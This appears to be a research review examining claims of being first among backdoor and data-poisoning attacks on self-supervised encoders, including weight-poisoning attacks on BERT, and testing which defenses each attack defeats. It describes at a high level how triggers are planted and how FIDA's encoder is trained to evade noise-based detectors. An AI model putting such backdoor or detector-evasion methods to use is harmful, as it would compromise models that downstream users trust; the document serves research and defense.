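| Saha and colleagues | May 2021 | To study backdoor attacks "for self-supervised learning" | All self-supervised learning |
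| Carlini and Terzis | June 2021 | "to study poisoning and backdoor attacks on multimodal contrastive learning methods" | Contrastive training on two kinds of data, such as images and captions |
| *BadEncoder* | August 2021 | "the first backdoor attack to self-supervised learning" | All self-supervised learning |
| Wang and colleagues | 2024 | "to explore this no-label backdoor setting" | Attackers who have only unlabeled data |
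| Zhou and colleagues | October 2026 | "the first systematic investigation of backdoor attacks against deep contrastive clustering" | Contrastive models whose output is clusters |

Saha et al., Wang et al. and Zhou et al. each say they are first as far as they know. The other two claims are unqualified. The wording of the two oldest claims comes from the 2022 versions of the papers.

### The three attacks of 2021

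Saha and colleagues posted their paper a few weeks before Carlini and Terzis posted theirs and about three months before *BadEncoder* appeared. In the 2022 version, Saha and colleagues call the other two papers concurrent work, which usually means that none of the groups could have built on the others' results. That is plausible for papers three months apart. If the work was concurrent, the other groups may have had the idea independently, even though Saha and colleagues posted first.

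Jia and colleagues also use the word "concurrent", but only for Carlini and Terzis, whose attacks they distinguish from their own because those need image-text pairs. They don't mention the May paper, though they cite an older attack by Saha on supervised classifiers. They still claim to be first in a version that thanks their reviewers for comments.

Carlini and Terzis cite the May paper as earlier work but count it among "prior supervised attacks", although its title contains "self-supervised". This mistake hardly affects their own claim, which covers only multimodal learning. Neither of the other two attacks contradicts that claim, because Saha and colleagues poisoned images without captions, and *BadEncoder*, which also put a backdoor into CLIP, came two months later.

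The August claim is therefore wrong as worded, even for image models alone. But BadEncoder does seem to be the first attack to plant a backdoor in a self-supervised image encoder by editing the finished model.

### Earlier backdoors in pretrained models

The idea that a backdoor can pass from a pretrained model to a classifier built on it is older than any of these papers. Gu and colleagues showed it in 2017, when they retrained their backdoored network to read Swedish traffic signs. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (2018), Ji and colleagues altered a feature extractor (another name for an encoder) so that a classifier built on it would misclassify one chosen image. Jia and colleagues cite this work and point out that the attack uses no trigger.

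In the Latent Backdoor Attack of 2019, the attacker plants the backdoor in a "teacher" classifier, which the victim fine-tunes into a "student" for a new task. The attack requires labeled images and works poorly on encoders, and Jia and colleagues point out that it can attack only one downstream task at a time.

The need for labels is the most important difference because it affects what the attacker must have. The poor results come from Jia and colleagues' own adaptation, and a better one might have done better. Latent backdoors are a clear forerunner of BadEncoder, but their teacher model learns from labels, so they don't contradict a claim about self-supervised learning.

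Language models are a bigger problem for both broad claims. BERT, a language model from 2018, learns by predicting missing words in unlabeled text, which is self-supervised learning under any common definition. Jia and colleagues also treat it as such, citing BERT as an example in their introduction and later describing how the field pretrains language models.

They also discuss an earlier attack on pretrained language models, *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (2021), but set it aside because it attacks text models, while theirs attacks image encoders, and because its attacker needs part of the downstream task's training data. These differences support a claim about image encoders or about attackers with little knowledge, but they don't show that an attack on a pretrained language model falls outside self-supervised learning.

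Two other attacks on language models came before May 2021. One of them, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020), altered BERT's weights so that classifiers fine-tuned from it reacted to rare trigger words. The attacker needed data from the downstream task or a similar one.

NeuBA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* in January 2021, drops that requirement. The attacker trains the pretrained model to give every input with the trigger the same preset output, and finds out later which label a downstream classifier assigns to that output. This training objective is close to the first of BadEncoder's three loss terms. The main difference is that BadEncoder's attacker chooses the class in advance, by training the encoder to give triggered images an output similar to that of a photograph of, say, a truck.

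If language models count, both claims are too broad. Adding the word "image" would correct the claim by Saha and colleagues, and most readers of a computer-vision paper would probably have assumed it anyway. The claim by Jia and colleagues is harder to defend, because their own definition includes text.

### Unlabeled data as an earlier target

Attacks on semi-supervised learning are easy to confuse with attacks on self-supervised learning because both fields are abbreviated "SSL". Two 2021 papers attacked semi-supervised models by poisoning their unlabeled training images. Carlini's *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* targeted a single image, while *DeHiB* planted a backdoor.

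Neither is an attack on self-supervised learning. In semi-supervised training, the model learns the classes from labeled images while it also trains on the poisoned images, so it can assign a class to a poisoned image. A model in self-supervised pretraining has no classes to assign.

Researchers had also attacked learning with no labels at all. Carlini and Terzis cite a 2010 study by Kloft and Laskov on anomaly detection (finding unusual data points) and a 2013 study by Biggio and colleagues on clustering.

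Saha and colleagues never claimed to be the first to poison unlabeled data, but later researchers sometimes credit them with it. In *FIDA*, an attack on face encoders, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) write that Saha and colleagues exposed the vulnerability of unlabeled data. More precisely, Saha and colleagues showed that a trigger in unlabeled images can survive self-supervised pretraining and affect a classifier that someone else trains later.

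### How new is an attacker without labels?

Wang and colleagues claim to be the first to explore the no-label setting. They also claim that every earlier backdoor attack requires knowing the labels of the poisoned samples. They add that the earlier attacks on self-supervised image models need many samples from the target class, and they name three: the patch attack by Saha and colleagues, BadEncoder and CTRL.

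The statement about target-class samples is true of CTRL and of the main attack by Saha and colleagues, but it is wrong about BadEncoder. Wang and colleagues describe BadEncoder as fine-tuning on target-class images with the trigger, whereas its attacker needs only one target-class image and puts no trigger on it. CorruptEncoder, which Zhang and colleagues had posted in 2022, needs three target-class images.

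Saha and colleagues' experiment with randomly chosen images also required no knowledge of classes, and its main aim was also to make the classifier fail, as in the no-label attack. So an attack without labels existed in 2021, though a weak one. Wang and colleagues use random selection as the baseline for their own methods. This baseline also contradicts their statement that no existing backdoor applies directly to the new setting.

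Wang and colleagues do seem to be the first to attack self-supervised pretraining by using the unlabeled images themselves to choose which ones to poison. Poisoning the images chosen this way works far better than poisoning random ones.

The best argument offered for treating no-label attacks as a separate setting is that they continue the progression from dirty-label to clean-label attacks. A dirty-label attacker changes the labels, a clean-label attacker knows them but doesn't change them, and a no-label attacker doesn't know them. Without labels, the attacker first has to find a group of images that belong together, which earlier attackers didn't have to do.

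The progression does not account for access to data, because an attacker without labels needs the whole dataset. Once the attacker has chosen which images to poison, the method is the same patch attack that Saha and colleagues described. The selection methods can therefore be seen as a replacement for the missing labels in an existing attack.

### A new kind of victim

Zhou and colleagues claim to be first only for deep contrastive clustering, and none of the earlier work described here contradicts that. The attacks on clustering by Chhabra and colleagues and by Villani and colleagues planted no triggers. Zhang and colleagues had poisoned SwAV, which trains by clustering, but they measured success with a downstream classifier.

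Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for treating clustering separately. First, earlier researchers measured what happens to a classifier, which reveals little about whether a trigger breaks up or merges clusters. Second, clustering models also train with a loss on the clusters themselves, which ordinary encoders lack. The first reason is sound, since an attack can scatter a class over several clusters without sending it to any particular one. The second is weaker, because Zhou and colleagues never tested whether the cluster loss helps the attacker.

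In HBDCC, the attacker still pastes a visible patch onto training images, but the target is a different kind of model, one that outputs clusters. It could fairly be called the first backdoor tested on such models.

### How papers of 2026 sort the attacks

Researchers still disagree about how to group these attacks. In *FIDA*, Chen and colleagues divide them into data poisoning and what they call "model injection", in which the attacker alters the encoder. They call BadEncoder a foundational example of model injection. The division is useful, but they apply it inconsistently.

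INACTIVE, the invisible trigger from 2025, belongs among attacks on a clean pretrained encoder, where *FIDA*'s introduction cites it, though it has also been classed as data poisoning. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, the paper that introduced it, explicitly adopts BadEncoder's threat model and assumes that the attacker can control the training that inserts the backdoor. The paper contrasts this with the data poisoning attacks CTRL and BLTO.

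*FIDA* cites eight works as data poisoning, but INACTIVE and DRUPE involve editing an encoder. Noisy Alignment does belong in the data-poisoning group, but *FIDA*'s introduction also lists it among attacks on finished encoders.

These errors can lead a reader to choose the wrong defense. Someone who believes that INACTIVE works by data poisoning might filter the training data, which doesn't help against an edited encoder.

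*The Platonic Defense* instead divides attacks by whether the encoder was trained on images alone or on images and text. The first group includes both data poisoning, such as CTRL, and model editing, such as BadEncoder. This suits a defense that checks representations regardless of how the backdoor got there, but it hides the difference between an attacker who posts images and one who publishes a model. The paper also cites Carlini and Terzis as the source of CorruptEncoder, which is by Zhang and colleagues.

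Papers also credit different work for poisoning unlabeled images. Zhou and colleagues' review of earlier work cites CorruptEncoder for showing that a small share of poisoned images can plant a backdoor in a contrastive encoder. Saha and colleagues had shown this the year before CorruptEncoder appeared.

### Two tests for a distinct setting

Researchers can describe a new setting by changing a single assumption, so it helps to ask whether the change matters.

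1. Take the best earlier attack and remove everything that the new attacker lacks. If it still works well, the new assumptions hardly restrict the attacker.
2. Take a defense that stopped earlier attacks and try it on the new one. If it fails, defenders face a different problem, even if the new attacker needs just as much as before.

The table applies both tests to the five attacks.

| Attack | Does an earlier attack still work? | Does an earlier defense fail? |
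|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Yes, patches on correctly labeled images | Yes, Neural Cleanse |
| Carlini and Terzis | Yes, patches on target-class images | Yes, PatchSearch |
| BadEncoder | Latent backdoors no, NeuBA perhaps | Yes, MNTD |
| No-label backdoor | Barely, with random selection | No, PatchSearch works |
| HBDCC | Probably, since it uses the same kind of patch | Not tested |

Saha and colleagues' attack fails the first test in an unusual way, because the earlier attack works on encoders even though it mostly failed when Turner and colleagues tried it on supervised classifiers. Saha and colleagues' attack passes the second test, because Neural Cleanse detected a patch backdoor in a supervised model but missed one in an encoder.

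Carlini and Terzis give their attacker the additional ability to write captions, so the first test was unlikely to favor them. Bansal and colleagues showed that adding patches to target-class images without changing the captions also works on CLIP. The defense results are clearer, since PatchSearch with its extra detector stopped the patch attack by Saha and colleagues but hardly affected the caption attack.

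The evidence on defenses against BadEncoder comes from Jia and colleagues, who designed the attack. They tried MNTD, which learns to recognize backdoored classifiers from examples. They trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored classifiers as examples, more than MNTD's designers had needed for earlier attacks, and tested it on 20 downstream classifiers, half of them built on a backdoored encoder. MNTD's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Jia and colleagues suspect that it failed because BadEncoder does not alter the training of the downstream classifier.

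A version of MNTD for encoders reached 52% in a test that used only six encoders. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that more training examples might help.

PatchGuard, a defense designed to guarantee correct predictions despite a small patch, lowered the attack's success rate to between 46% and 60% but could not guarantee a correct prediction for any image. Providing that guarantee is harder than stopping a backdoor, because the guarantee must hold even when each image has a different patch, while a backdoor uses the same patch throughout.

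FIDA shows why the two tests need to be separate. Its attacker has the same resources as BadEncoder's, which are a clean encoder, a collection of unlabeled images and a few reference images. The trigger is a change to the face, such as red lips or glasses. Some defenses add noise to an input and flag it if its representation hardly changes, as happens with many older backdoors. Chen and colleagues therefore train the encoder so that the representations of triggered faces change more under noise, and report that this evades the noise-based defenses they tried. The attacker needs nothing new, but a defender who relied on noise would need another method.

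The no-label backdoor is the reverse case. It gives defenders little new to worry about, because PatchSearch stops it and fine-tuning affects it about as much as it affects an attack with labels. The argument that it is a distinct setting rests on the first test, where Wang and colleagues compare their choice of samples to poison only with random choices and with those of an attacker who has labels.

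PoisonedEncoder's backdoor version, from 2022, may be a stronger rival. It combines a picture containing the trigger with a reference image, and the attacker needs to recognize the reference image only to choose the class. Someone without labels could take any picture from the dataset, add a few of its nearest neighbors as more reference images, and accept whatever class results. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who only adds triggers to existing images, so this would go beyond their setting, but a person who republishes a dataset could easily replace some pictures as well. If the attack worked that way, an attacker without labels would need a new way of choosing images only when they couldn't combine them.
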